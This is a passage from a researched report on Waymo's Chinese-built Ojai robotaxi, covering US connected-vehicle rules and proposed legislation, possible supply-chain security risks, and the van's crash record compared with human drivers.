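Interest is also left out, and it could be large now that Waymo is borrowing to buy vehicles. At an assumed 7% a year, interest on a $125,000 loan would be $8,750 in the first year, or about 16 cents a mile for a van driving 150 miles a day, which is as much as the import duty.

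### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

The second vehicle for the sixth-generation Driver is the Ioniq 5, an electric crossover that Hyundai builds in Georgia, so Waymo pays no import duty on it. If the Driver costs the same in both vehicles, the Ioniq 5 will be cheaper than the Ojai as long as Hyundai charges Waymo less than about $77,000 for the base car. Hyundai sells the ordinary version to the public for far less. Neither company appears to have published Waymo's price, which would include any changes Hyundai makes for it.

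The Ojai still has the better cabin for a taxi, with its sliding doors and flat floor. But if the Ioniq 5 were, say, $30,000 cheaper, it would save 10 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, and Waymo would have to decide whether the Ojai's extra comfort was worth that much to riders.

The Ioniq 5 is several months behind the Ojai. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported on 8 July that the cars were beginning to drive themselves with an autonomous specialist on board. The August photographs of Mesa showed a dozen of them fitted with Waymo's equipment, the first finished cars to appear there. They were still in testing on 1 September, and Waymo does not appear to have announced rides without a specialist since then, even for employees.

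The Ojai took about six months to go from driverless employee trips to a full public opening in its first three cities. The Ioniq 5 might be quicker, because the Driver has already carried passengers in another vehicle and California has now ruled on the Ojai. Even so, the Ioniq 5 is unlikely to carry large numbers of people before 2027.

The Ioniq 5 also gives Waymo a fallback if the United States were to block Chinese-built vehicles. Axios suggests that Waymo could then use the Ioniq 5 in the United States and send future Zeekr vans to markets abroad. London is one possible destination, but Waymo was still testing with Jaguars there in August and has not said it will use the Ojai in Europe.

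## Do US rules on Chinese vehicle technology allow it?

The Ojai probably complies with the Connected Vehicles Rule, the current US rule on Chinese technology in cars. The rule restricts the system that links a vehicle to outside networks and the software that drives it, and Waymo says it supplies both itself. The rule doesn't ban a vehicle simply because a Chinese factory built it. A Senate bill would also ban the vehicle itself, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

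The Commerce Department adopted the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of the rule, explains in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) that it wants to stop China and Russia from extracting the data cars collect or controlling cars remotely.

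### The technology it restricts

A vehicle connectivity system (VCS) is the hardware and software that directly enables a vehicle to send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals. The rule, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), excludes equipment used only for sensing, such as lidar, radar and cameras. It also excludes one-way receivers such as GPS and FM radio, some wireless keys, and the power supply.

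An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can do all the driving for a sustained period. The Bureau of Industry and Security interprets this to mean Level 3 and above, so ordinary driver assistance doesn't count. For an ADS, the rule restricts only the software.

A carmaker can therefore use Chinese lidar without breaking the rule. Several companies and groups objected to this during the public consultation. The bureau agreed that Chinese lidar might be a risk, but decided to start with the driving software because the software has access to more data and more control over the car.

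The restricted programs are called "covered software." They include applications, operating systems and middleware (software that connects other programs or devices) that run on the main processors of either system. The rule makes three exceptions:

- Firmware, the software written for a particular component to control it.
- Open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own use and not shared the result.
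- Code finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese control maintains or changes it after that date.

The bureau treats a whole self-driving software suite as Chinese if one component comes from a Chinese company, however little code that component contains.

### Whom it binds and what it forbids

The rule's bans depend on whether a company is "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia. Any company based or incorporated in China meets this test, even if Americans own it. A company elsewhere meets it if Chinese owners can make its important decisions through a majority stake, board seats, a special share or a contract. The bureau refused to set a percentage, because companies could adjust their shareholdings to stay just below it. Employing Chinese citizens outside China isn't enough on its own.

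Zeekr clearly meets the test. So does its engineering subsidiary in Gothenburg, since the parent company is Chinese.

| Who is bound | What they may not do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Importers of VCS hardware | Import VCS hardware that a Chinese-controlled company designed, developed, made or supplied | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts not tied to a model year |
| Manufacturers of connected vehicles | Import or sell finished vehicles containing covered software from a Chinese-controlled company | Model year 2027 |
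| Manufacturers that are themselves Chinese-controlled | Sell finished vehicles with any VCS hardware or covered software, wherever it came from, or run commercial services with self-driving vehicles | Model year 2027 |

The same bans apply to Russian companies. They cover only "knowing" violations, but a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them.

A "manufacturer" here is a US person or company that assembles finished vehicles in the United States, imports finished vehicles, or adds self-driving software to them. In each case the vehicles must be for sale in the United States. The bureau included the third activity to cover companies that buy vehicles from someone else and install their own self-driving system, which describes Waymo's business.

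### Declarations and authorizations

A company whose vehicles contain covered software must send the bureau a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. In it, the company certifies that the software doesn't come from a Chinese- or Russian-controlled source and that it has checked its suppliers. It may rely on the suppliers' statements, but it must keep records for ten years and produce them on request. A similar declaration will apply to imported VCS hardware.

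Carmakers also have to file a declaration for legal software from friendly countries, such as connectivity software licensed from a German company. Software with no foreign interest doesn't need one, and foreign shareholders don't trigger the requirement unless they have some control.

A company that wants to do something the rule forbids can apply for a specific authorization. The bureau aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer. It considers how easily China could extract data or manipulate the vehicle, and how the company proposes to reduce those risks. It may attach conditions such as outside audits. Neither the applications nor the decisions are public.

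A deliberate violation of the rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Applying the rule to the Ojai

1. **The type of vehicle.** The rule covers road vehicles with wireless connections and a maximum loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The finished Ojai is connected, and a five-seat van of its size is almost certainly below the limit.
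2. **The model year.** The bans on software and on Chinese-controlled manufacturers start with model year 2027. Waymo described the van in its January 2026 crash report as a 2025 model, so at least some of the fleet is exempt from both. A model year can differ from the calendar year of production, and Waymo does not appear to have said when it will start, or whether it has started, receiving 2027 models.
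3. **The manufacturer.** Under the rule, installing an ADS is part of manufacturing a vehicle. The Ojai is therefore unfinished when it lands in Los Angeles, and Waymo becomes its manufacturer by finishing it in Arizona. Waymo is American-owned, so the ban on Chinese-controlled manufacturers doesn't apply to it.
4. **What Zeekr supplies.** If the base vehicle has no VCS and no part of an ADS, Zeekr supplies nothing that the rule restricts. The body, motor, battery and seats can all be Chinese.
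5. **What Waymo adds.** Waymo's software must have no Chinese-controlled source, and from model year 2030 neither may its imported communications hardware. Fitting the parts in Arizona isn't enough. The bureau gives the example of a communications unit assembled in a third country around a microcontroller made in China, which a company could not import.
6. **The paperwork.** Waymo has to file a declaration for each model year from 2027 if its covered software involves a foreign interest, such as a licence from a foreign supplier. If everything is its own American work, it may not need one.

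When Waymo told Axios that it complies, it relied mainly on the fourth step and on installing its own technology in Arizona.

The place of installation matters. In another of the bureau's examples, a Chinese contract manufacturer assembles cars in a third country for an American company and installs the regulated systems. The bureau counts the installation as "supplying" those systems, so the American company can't import the cars without an authorization. Waymo therefore couldn't save money by having Zeekr install its modems and computers in Ningbo, even if every part were American.

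### Where Waymo's argument is less certain

The hardest question is whether the rule covers Zeekr's remaining software. An electric van needs software to run its brakes, steering, motor and battery, and some of that software has to carry out the Waymo Driver's commands. The rule would cover a Zeekr program if it "directly enables" the ADS and runs on one of that system's main processors.

The history of the rule favours Waymo. In March 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security was considering regulating six systems, including vehicle operating systems, driver assistance and battery management. It narrowed the list to two after companies complained that the scope was too wide. It also said it had chosen not to regulate hardware such as actuators and the small control units spread around a car. The software inside a brake controller is probably firmware, which is exempt.

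But if a central computer from Zeekr translates Waymo's instructions for the brakes and steering, the program that does this might count as middleware. The bureau admits that there is no "bright line" between middleware and firmware. If the program did count as middleware, the bureau's rule about a single Chinese component would affect the whole self-driving suite. The exception for older code might help, but only until Zeekr updated the program. Waymo could avoid the problem by writing this software itself, and may well have done so, but it has not published enough about the van's electronics for outsiders to check.

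Any wireless equipment left in the base vehicle could also fall under the rules. The bureau notes that a battery management system with its own cellular module could count as a VCS. Waymo says the vans arrive with "no connectivity", which would rule this out if that is true of every component.

There is also some doubt about whether the rule covers Zeekr as a contract manufacturer. During the consultation, companies asked the bureau to exempt anyone who hires another firm to build vehicles for their own self-driving system. The bureau refused and wrote that Chinese-controlled contract manufacturers are subject to the rule, which, read broadly, could include Zeekr. However, its explanation concerns manufacturers that install VCS hardware or covered software, which Waymo says Zeekr doesn't do. The ban on Chinese-controlled manufacturers also binds only US persons, and the company building the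 vans in Ningbo isn't a US person.

If a US subsidiary of Geely imported the vans and sold them to Waymo, it could be a Chinese-controlled manufacturer under the rule, provided the vans already counted as finished connected vehicles. The published customs records don't name Waymo as the recipient, so this arrangement is hard to rule out. But without a wireless connection, the base vehicle isn't a connected vehicle, and the sale would be legal.

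Waymo could settle most of these questions by asking the bureau for an advisory opinion, which normally takes 60 days. The company does not appear to have said whether it has received one. The bureau can also notify a company, without being asked, that it needs a specific authorization.

### Two claims in the press

Payne (2026) claims in *Spotted in Detroit* that the restrictions on Chinese cars don't apply to the Ojai because Waymo doesn't sell the vans to the public.

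The rule has no general exception for vehicles that consumers can't buy. It defines a sale as distributing a new vehicle "for purchase, lease, or other commercial operations" for a price. The hardware ban covers parts for vehicles that will be sold or operated in the United States. The bureau says, as an example, that a Chinese-controlled robotaxi company would need an authorization to carry passengers.

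A narrower claim is more plausible, that Waymo may never "sell" a van in the rule's sense because it keeps its vans and sells rides. The rule has a separate ban on commercial self-driving services, which would hardly be necessary if running a taxi fleet always counted as selling vehicles. That ban applies only to Chinese-controlled manufacturers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that hiring another company to build vehicles for one's own self-driving system could be a sale, depending on who holds the vehicles and the legal rights to them at each stage. In one passage it says that it changed the definition of a sale to bring such arrangements within the rule, and in another that it kept the definition it had first proposed. Waymo would be unwise to rely only on the argument that no sale takes place. If it sold its vans to a finance company and leased them back, for example, that would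 probably count as a sale under the rule.

The exemptions in the eCFR depend on the vehicle's model year or, for some hardware, the date of import, so the other claim, that contracts signed before 2030 are exempt, is wrong. If Waymo signed a contract in 2026 for vans of model year 2030, those vans would still have to meet the hardware rules in full.

The mistake may come from the hardware ban's starting date. Vehicles from before model year 2030 are exempt from that ban, and companies can keep importing parts to repair them after it starts. Waymo could still replace a broken modem in an older Ojai in the 2030s. The software ban starts earlier, with model year 2027, and applies no matter when the company ordered the vehicle.

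### Polestar, Volvo and Ford

Other carmakers have had more trouble with the rule than Waymo. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that several companies were seeking permission to keep selling models they had sold in the US for years.

In June 2026, the government refused an authorization to Polestar, another electric car brand that Geely controls. Polestar said it must stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*).

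Polestar couldn't solve its problem by changing suppliers, because a Chinese-controlled manufacturer may not sell connected cars in the United States even if it builds them there with only American software. The bureau reasons that a manufacturer has privileged access to every system in a car before selling it.

Volvo needed an authorization for the same reason and said in May that it had received one. Because the decisions are secret, it is unclear why the government treated two Geely brands differently.

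Ford is closer to Waymo's position because it is an American company with a vehicle built in China. Its Lincoln Nautilus SUV runs software that Ford says it developed in the United States, but the software is installed in China, so Ford needs an authorization. In June, Ford expected to start importing the 2027 model the following January. Ford does not appear to have announced a decision since.

| Vehicle | Who controls the manufacturer | Where the regulated software goes in | Position under the rule |
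|---|---|---|---|
| Polestar's cars | Geely | Makes no difference | Refused authorization; US sales end from model year 2027 |
| Volvo's cars | Geely | Makes no difference | Authorized in May 2026 |
| Lincoln Nautilus | Ford | China | Applied for authorization |
| Waymo Ojai | Waymo | Arizona | Needs no authorization if Waymo's account of the base vehicle is right |

Waymo differs from Polestar in its ownership and from Ford in where it installs the software, so the bureau's refusal to authorize Polestar doesn't mean that the Ojai is illegal. The refusal does suggest that Waymo might not get an authorization if the bureau ever decides that it needs one, although Volvo's success shows that a connection to Geely doesn't always rule one out.

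General Motors has taken another route with the Buick Envision, which it builds in China. It plans to move production to Kansas from 2028.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, want to replace these distinctions with something much closer to a complete ban. Their bill would ban importing, manufacturing, selling, reselling or integrating connected vehicles linked to China or another foreign adversary, along with their software and hardware, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026). It would also cover joint ventures and companies under Chinese control.

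The restrictions on vehicles and software would start in 2027 and those on hardware in 2030, as under the current rule. The Commerce Department could block other technologies it considered risky. It could also grant waivers, with oversight by Congress.

Axios reports that the bill would prohibit vehicles made in China even if their connectivity and self-driving software were American. This is the important change for the Ojai, because it would greatly weaken Waymo's best defence under the current rule. Waymo might still argue that the base vehicle isn't "connected" when it arrives, but the ban on integration seems likely to stop it from finishing the van in Arizona.

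The summary doesn't list operating a vehicle among the banned activities, which suggests vans already carrying passengers could continue. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the current rule doesn't apply to vehicles already on the road. But Moreno's office also promises "no Chinese vehicles or their connected components on American soil," which sounds much stricter.

Vans still waiting for Waymo's equipment would be at greater risk. In August, about 270 of the Ojais at the Mesa plant lacked it, and more were probably in storage. If the bill passed without an exception for these vans, Waymo might be unable to finish them or resell them in the United States. Waymo therefore has a reason to finish them quickly, besides wanting more cars in service.

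Waymo told Axios that the House has been considering legislation on the same subject. The current rule deliberately has no ownership thresholds, but *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reported in July that proposed legislation would introduce them, and that they could affect carmakers based outside China.

Neither chamber appears to have passed the Moreno–Slotkin bill by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

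### The arguments over a wider ban

The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno says that connected cars can record where people go, collect personal information and map the infrastructure around them. It argues that if companies such as BYD and Geely control the technology, Chinese intelligence law could give Beijing access to the data, or someone could take over vehicles remotely. The office also says that subsidized Chinese cars have crushed carmakers in other countries and could threaten millions of American workers.

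The economic argument applies less to the Ojai than to a cheap Chinese car sold to the public. But each Ojai may take the place of a vehicle that workers could build in the United States, such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

The security case for the bill is strongest if the danger extends beyond the two systems that the rule restricts. For example, the present rule leaves a gap if a hidden radio or a compromised brake controller could do serious harm. But if controlling those two systems is enough, banning a base vehicle that contains neither adds cost without much protection.

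Companies raised several objections to the current rule, and these would apply even more strongly to a wider ban. One company told the bureau that the threats were hypothetical because Chinese firms had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The bureau replied that it wanted to act before an attack, and that China might decide the strategic benefit of one was worth the consequences.

Others worried about cost and disruption. Mema, an association of parts suppliers, pointed out that teams around the world develop automotive software together and asked whether the limits would reach "a single line of code." Researchers at Rhodium Group expect the hardware restrictions to be harder to meet than the software ones. In 2025, the bureau decided against regulating self-driving hardware because it thought the economic damage would be out of proportion to the security benefit.

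Ownership rules can also affect companies based outside China. The Italian tyremaker Pirelli warned that the current rule might ban one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder, according to AsiaOne. Italy's government responded by limiting how many board members that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would start making the product in the United States.

Waymo has not publicly opposed the bill. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company supports "the broader aims of the industry and the bill's authors," that the Waymo Driver is American-made, and that Waymo intends to comply with the protections in the House and Senate bills. This could mean Waymo expects an exception or waiver for the Ojai, or is prepared to stop importing the van.

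## Could a Chinese-built vehicle be a security risk?

A Chinese-built vehicle could be a security risk, but there is no public evidence that the Ojai has sent data to China or contains hidden equipment for doing so. Critics worry that data might reach China or that someone might interfere with the driving. Spying or sabotage through the van would require something in it that Waymo had failed to find or contain. Critics also worry about Waymo's existing dependence on Zeekr for vans and parts.

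### The February 2026 Senate hearing

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified about self-driving cars at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026. The committee's announcement, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), also listed witnesses from Tesla, an industry association and a university. In his *Written Testimony* (2026), Peña warned that America was in a global race with Chinese self-driving companies. He wrote that Waymo fits vehicles in Arizona with hardware and software designed in America, but he did not name Zeekr or Geely.

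Senator Bernie Moreno, who later co-sponsored the bill to ban Chinese-linked vehicles, told Peña that "it seems like you're getting in bed with China," according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). He asked how letting in cars made by a Geely subsidiary could advance American interests, and called it a "backdoor way of bypassing the connected vehicle rule."

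Peña replied that the Geely vehicles have no smarts and no connectivity, that Waymo installs its own system in America, and that "we don't share any information whatsoever." He added that a stable supply of vehicles lets Waymo grow faster, which helps the United States stay ahead of China. Moreno called this "completely ridiculous."

Senator Bernie Moreno overstated the law when he said Chinese-made cars are not allowed into the US market. Ford and General Motors both sell models in the US that they build in China. His office's notice of the exchange is similarly inaccurate in referring to "Chinese Autonomous Vehicles," because the dispute is about a Chinese vehicle with an American self-driving system.

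Peña gave no evidence for Waymo's account of what is in the van, and Moreno didn't ask for any. Moreno then asked about fares and whether Waymo would use riders' data for advertising. Peña said Waymo didn't plan to, but he didn't know whether that might change. The advertising question concerns Alphabet and would be the same whoever built the van.

Senators besides Moreno also had doubts. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that members of both parties wanted reassurance about cybersecurity, among other things.

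### What "no smarts" leaves in the van

Taken literally, "no smarts" can't be right. An electric van needs many small computers just to work as a van, and in general they include:

- a brake controller, which turns a command into pressure at the wheels and stops them from locking
- a steering controller, which runs the motor that helps turn the wheels
- a battery controller, which monitors the cells and can disconnect them if they overheat
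- door controllers, which move the doors and stop them if someone is in the way

Each runs software, usually written by the carmaker or the part's supplier. One of Zeekr's 2025 recalls was a software update, so the base vehicle clearly had some software of its own. Peña presumably meant that it has no self-driving computer and none of the online features of a modern car. Waymo's phrase "non-connected base vehicles," which de Boer quotes in *Meet Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi*, is more accurate.

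Removing the network link reduces the risk a good deal. If a brake controller has no radio and no route to one, nobody can send it commands or receive data from it remotely. An attacker would need physical access to the van or would have to have tampered with it beforehand.

The lack of a link doesn't show that every part is trustworthy. A controller can pass all its ordinary tests and still contain code that nobody outside the supplier has read. The claim that there is no link also covers every component in the van, including any from Zeekr's own suppliers.

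"No connectivity" describes the van only as shipped, because Waymo adds its own communications equipment in Arizona. The Waymo Driver also has to exchange messages with the brakes, steering and motor to drive the van. The security risk therefore depends heavily on how well Waymo separates its connected computers from Zeekr's controllers, and Waymo has published little about that.

### Data reaching China

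For the Ojai to leak data to China, one of its parts would have to record or gain access to valuable information. That part would also have to send the information out, through either a hidden radio or Waymo's own connection, without Waymo detecting the traffic.

The ordinary controllers in the base vehicle collect fairly little information, such as wheel speed, steering angle, battery charge and when the doors open. Someone who knew where a trip started could use the speed and steering data to work out the route, but not who was on board. A hidden microphone or camera would be much more useful to a spy, but an inspector could find it.

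Most of the sensitive data comes from equipment that Waymo adds. Senator John Curtis of Utah, who had just seen Waymo's cars all over Los Angeles, told the hearing that they could collect a "staggering" amount of data. He was thinking of the Jaguar, which has more than twice as many cameras as the Ojai. Peña answered that Waymo doesn't share information that identifies riders, and that it collects data on the road only to improve the Driver.

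A robotaxi built by Hyundai would collect the same images. The van's Chinese origin adds to that risk only if one of Zeekr's parts can access Waymo's data. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Keep Chinese autonomous vehicles off the road* (2026) claims that much of the camera, lidar and radar technology comes directly from Zeekr, but it cites no evidence, and Peña testified that Waymo designs and builds the system itself.

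The piece's argument about Chinese law is better supported. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so Zeekr might not be able to refuse a request. The piece also notes that Geely's chairman sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government.

But Zeekr can only hand over what it has, which is the van's design and Waymo's orders if Waymo shares nothing else and the van has no hidden link. The law would matter more if officials could make Zeekr add something to the van before it shipped. Neither the law nor the chairman's post is evidence that officials have done this.

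Replacing Zeekr wouldn't remove Chinese electronics from American cars. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Miller (2026) told a commission advising Congress that modern cars in general pose a significant data and cybersecurity risk. He said that Chinese cars are rare in the United States, but that the use of Chinese components in American carmakers' supply chains has surged. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 may well contain Chinese components too.

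### Interference with the driving

To make an Ojai drive dangerously, someone would have to get a harmful command or program into a part that affects its motion, and Waymo's safeguards would have to fail.

Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked Peña about this at the hearing. Peña said that Waymo isolates the safety-critical systems from outside connections, so that "you cannot actually hack into it, connect to it and drive it remotely." He wasn't aware of anyone ever having gained access to the data or controls of a Waymo vehicle. (The hearing also covered Waymo's remote staff overseas, but that is a separate issue from who built the van.)

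Peña's answer covers an attack from outside. A part compromised at the factory would already be inside the vehicle, and its software could be written to misbehave in particular circumstances, so it might not need an outside signal. Isolation from the internet offers little protection against that. Preventing it requires checking the part and its software, and limiting what any one part can do.

Updates are a related problem. If Zeekr fixes a fault in a controller, the new program is still Zeekr's code, even if a technician installs it by cable at a Waymo depot. Tesla's witness, Lars Moravy, told Kim that two people with separate keys must approve any such software before it goes into a Tesla, and that Tesla pays hackers to attack its cars. Peña spoke more generally of risk assessments and testing, so it isn't clear who reviews Zeekr's updates or whether they see the source code.

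A Level 4 vehicle needs backups for its brakes and steering, so one bad controller alone shouldn't cause a crash. The backup protects less if the same supplier made both controllers and they share the flaw.

Thousands of Ojais also contain the same parts, and an attacker could cause trouble without making them crash. During the San Francisco blackout, scores of stationary robotaxis caused a lot of disruption.

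But sabotage would be much harder to hide than spying. If many vans failed in the same way, investigators would soon look at Zeekr, and Geely could lose its business in America and probably elsewhere. That makes sabotage unlikely in ordinary times. It is a more serious possibility in a war or a crisis over Taiwan, when China might care less about Geely's sales.

### Depending on Zeekr

Even without a hidden device in the vans, Waymo would have a supply problem if Zeekr stopped delivering vans or parts when Waymo had neither enough stock nor another vehicle ready. A US ban, a Chinese export restriction or an ordinary commercial dispute could stop deliveries.

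When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether supply chains constrained Waymo, Peña acknowledged that the company likes a stable supply of vehicles and is affected by disruptions. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan then said he was glad that Waymo was "moving away from this partnership" with China. Peña neither confirmed nor corrected this, and repeated that Waymo uses a variety of vehicles. Zeekr continued to ship Waymo several hundred vans a month over the next six months.

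Waymo can't go back to its old supplier because Jaguar has stopped making the I-Pace, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets*. The Ioniq 5 wasn't yet ready to take over.

In August, Waymo still had a reserve of roughly 2,200 imported vans to equip. These would supply the Arizona plant for about nine months at its estimated mid-2026 pace, but only two months at the pace Waymo needs to meet its 2027 target. Both estimates are slightly high because Waymo had also equipped some vans for testing and mapping.

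Repairs could be a longer-lasting problem. Other companies can probably supply brake pads and tyres, but the doors, glass, body panels and battery packs are made for this model. Zeekr doesn't sell the van's nearest relative, the Mix, in the United States, so there is no large American market in spare parts. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in the Miami Herald, said the Ojai was in around 15 cities, including those where Waymo was only testing. Waymo could stockpile parts or take them from vans it hasn't yet converted.

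Software would be harder to replace. If a fault turned up in the battery controller after Zeekr had withdrawn, Waymo would need either a new controller or the source code and tools to fix the old one. Nothing public indicates whether Waymo's contract gives it the code and tools. Axios raises the option of sending future vans overseas, but that wouldn't help Waymo repair the ones already in America.

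### Cummings's demand for an inspection

In October 2026, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said she would have to get into the van and examine it herself to know whether Waymo's account of it was true, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). She thought it entirely possible that China had fitted sensors that record data and send it back to China. Lauren Fix, a motoring commentator, raised a similar concern in November, asking in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (Fix, 2026) who is checking Waymo's assurances.

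Waymo rejected Cummings's concern. According to Punjabi Jagran, the company said it tests its vehicles and gives Zeekr no rider information, vehicle telemetry (automatic readings from the van), source code or data collected by the self-driving system.

The second part of this reply is more specific than what Peña told the Senate, but it covers only what Waymo hands over. Cummings was asking what a hidden part might take without Waymo's knowledge. The testing addresses her question, but its value depends on what Waymo looks for. The Punjabi word in the report can mean either safety or security. A crash or brake test wouldn't find a concealed radio, but a proper security test might. Waymo does not appear to have published its methods or results.

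Cummings presented no evidence that the van contains such sensors, and "entirely possible" is a weak claim. She is right, though, that outsiders can't settle the question from Waymo's statements. The company has a strong interest in finding anything hidden, since the programme could end if someone else found it first, but it has an equally strong interest in reassuring the public.

### What inspections have found

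No independent inspection or security audit of the Ojai appears to be public. Peña's written testimony mentions an audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, but it examined how Waymo puts together its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough to deploy, and didn't include a search of Zeekr's electronics. Federal safety standards don't require such a search, and companies largely certify their own compliance with the Connected Vehicles Rule.

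Inspectors have found unexpected communications equipment in other Chinese-made products. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts who took apart solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, found cellular radios that the product documents didn't list. Reuters cited two unnamed people and didn't identify the manufacturers. That August, the Federal Highway Administration warned that such radios had turned up in some foreign-made inverters and battery systems of the kind used for roadside equipment, and it advised operators to scan for unexpected signals. An undocumented radio could be there for maintenance, and neither account established that anyone had used one for spying or sabotage.

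The closest comparison to the Ojai is a 2025 test by Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, of a Chinese bus made by Yutong and a Dutch one made by VDL. Ruter examined both underground, away from outside signals. Yutong could access its bus's systems, including the controls for the battery and power supply, over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop or disable the bus, but not drive it remotely. The bus's cameras weren't connected to the internet. VDL's bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

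Yutong's link was a maintenance feature of a kind many carmakers use. Ruter's findings show that a manufacturer's remote access can be a risk even without secret hardware, which is a reason to ship the Ojai without a connection, as Waymo says Zeekr does. They also show that a transport company can check a claim like Waymo's for itself.

Inspectors could test the Ojai in a similar way by comparing the parts list with every chip that can communicate, and by listening for transmissions while Waymo's own equipment is switched off. A hidden radio would prove Cummings's point, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence, because a radio might not transmit during the test and the controllers' software is much harder to examine than their circuit boards. Zeekr could also change parts or software later, so inspectors would need to test randomly chosen vans from new shipments and repeat the test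 after software updates.

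## How safe is it compared with human drivers?

Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but almost all of that record comes from the fifth-generation Waymo Driver on the Jaguar I-Pace. The Ojai has driven with nobody at the wheel only since February 2026, and Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage or crash rates for it. The Ojai is probably also safer than an average human driver, because it shares most of its software with the I-Pace, but the public data can't yet confirm this.

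### The Ojai's own record

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet added about 51 million miles in three months, or roughly 150 miles per day for each of some 3,800 vehicles. If 100 Ojais had driven that far every day from 12 February to 30 June, they would have contributed about 2 million miles, less than 1% of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since Waymo was only launching its first 100 or so Ojais in late May.

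By early December, Ojais may have driven a total of about 10 million miles. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It assumes that the fleet grew steadily from 100 Ojais in late May to 300 in mid-August and 600 in November, and that each drove 150 miles a day. The figure of 600 is the approximate difference between the whole driverless fleet in November, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts at 4,488, and the 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) listed in July. The remaining vehicles have the sixth-generation system.

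Ten million miles would be enough to compare the Ojai's injury-crash rate with that of human drivers. Over that distance, there would be about 38 injury crashes at the human rate on Waymo's data page and about 7 at the Waymo fleet's rate, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. Serious injuries are much rarer, about two at the human rate, so even a record with none would be weak evidence that the Ojai is safer. Waymo says that dividing its data by hardware would weaken the statistics. That is a good reason not to publish a serious-injury rate for the Ojai, but a weaker reason not to publish an injury-crash rate.

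Some federal crash reports identify the van. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems, and each report includes part of the vehicle's identification number. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* pages match these numbers to known vehicles and list the Ojai under its old name, the Zeekr RT.

The self-driving system was on in five of ten such reports. A garbage truck reversed into the stationary Ojai in one report, another van reversed into it in a second, and an SUV rear-ended it in a third. The other two reports describe a collision with a pickup truck at an intersection, with no reported injuries, and a crash with a scooter rider, who alleged moderate injuries.

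A person was driving in the other five crashes. One test driver went to hospital with moderate injuries after a crash with a pickup, and another hit three parked vehicles. In the third crash, a parked car was pushed into the one in front. The van was reversing in the last two, hitting a parked car in one and colliding with an SUV in the other. Human driving also explains the Ojai's best-known crash, near Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles in January 2026. *Waymo, Zeekr-Built 'Ojai' Robotaxi Crashes In Los Angeles During Testing* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video in which the van veers onto grass, returns to the street and hits several parked cars.

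These ten reports are not a full count, and calculating a crash rate would require matching mileage. The crashes that happened while a human was driving are not evidence of how safely the Waymo Driver drives.

### Four comparisons with human drivers

Most of the evidence on the older vehicles comes from Waymo or from people working with it. Waymo researchers wrote the study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), and Waymo's data page extends that study's method to newer mileage. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, paid for the most independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

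| Source | Rider-only miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Insurance claims in the same areas | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
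| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

All four depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself. The crash counts are harder to distort, because NHTSA requires Waymo to report crashes and can investigate gaps in the reports.

The insurance study has the fewest events, with nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The percentages imply that human drivers would have produced about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims. Although two injury claims is a small number, it is too far below 25 to be luck.

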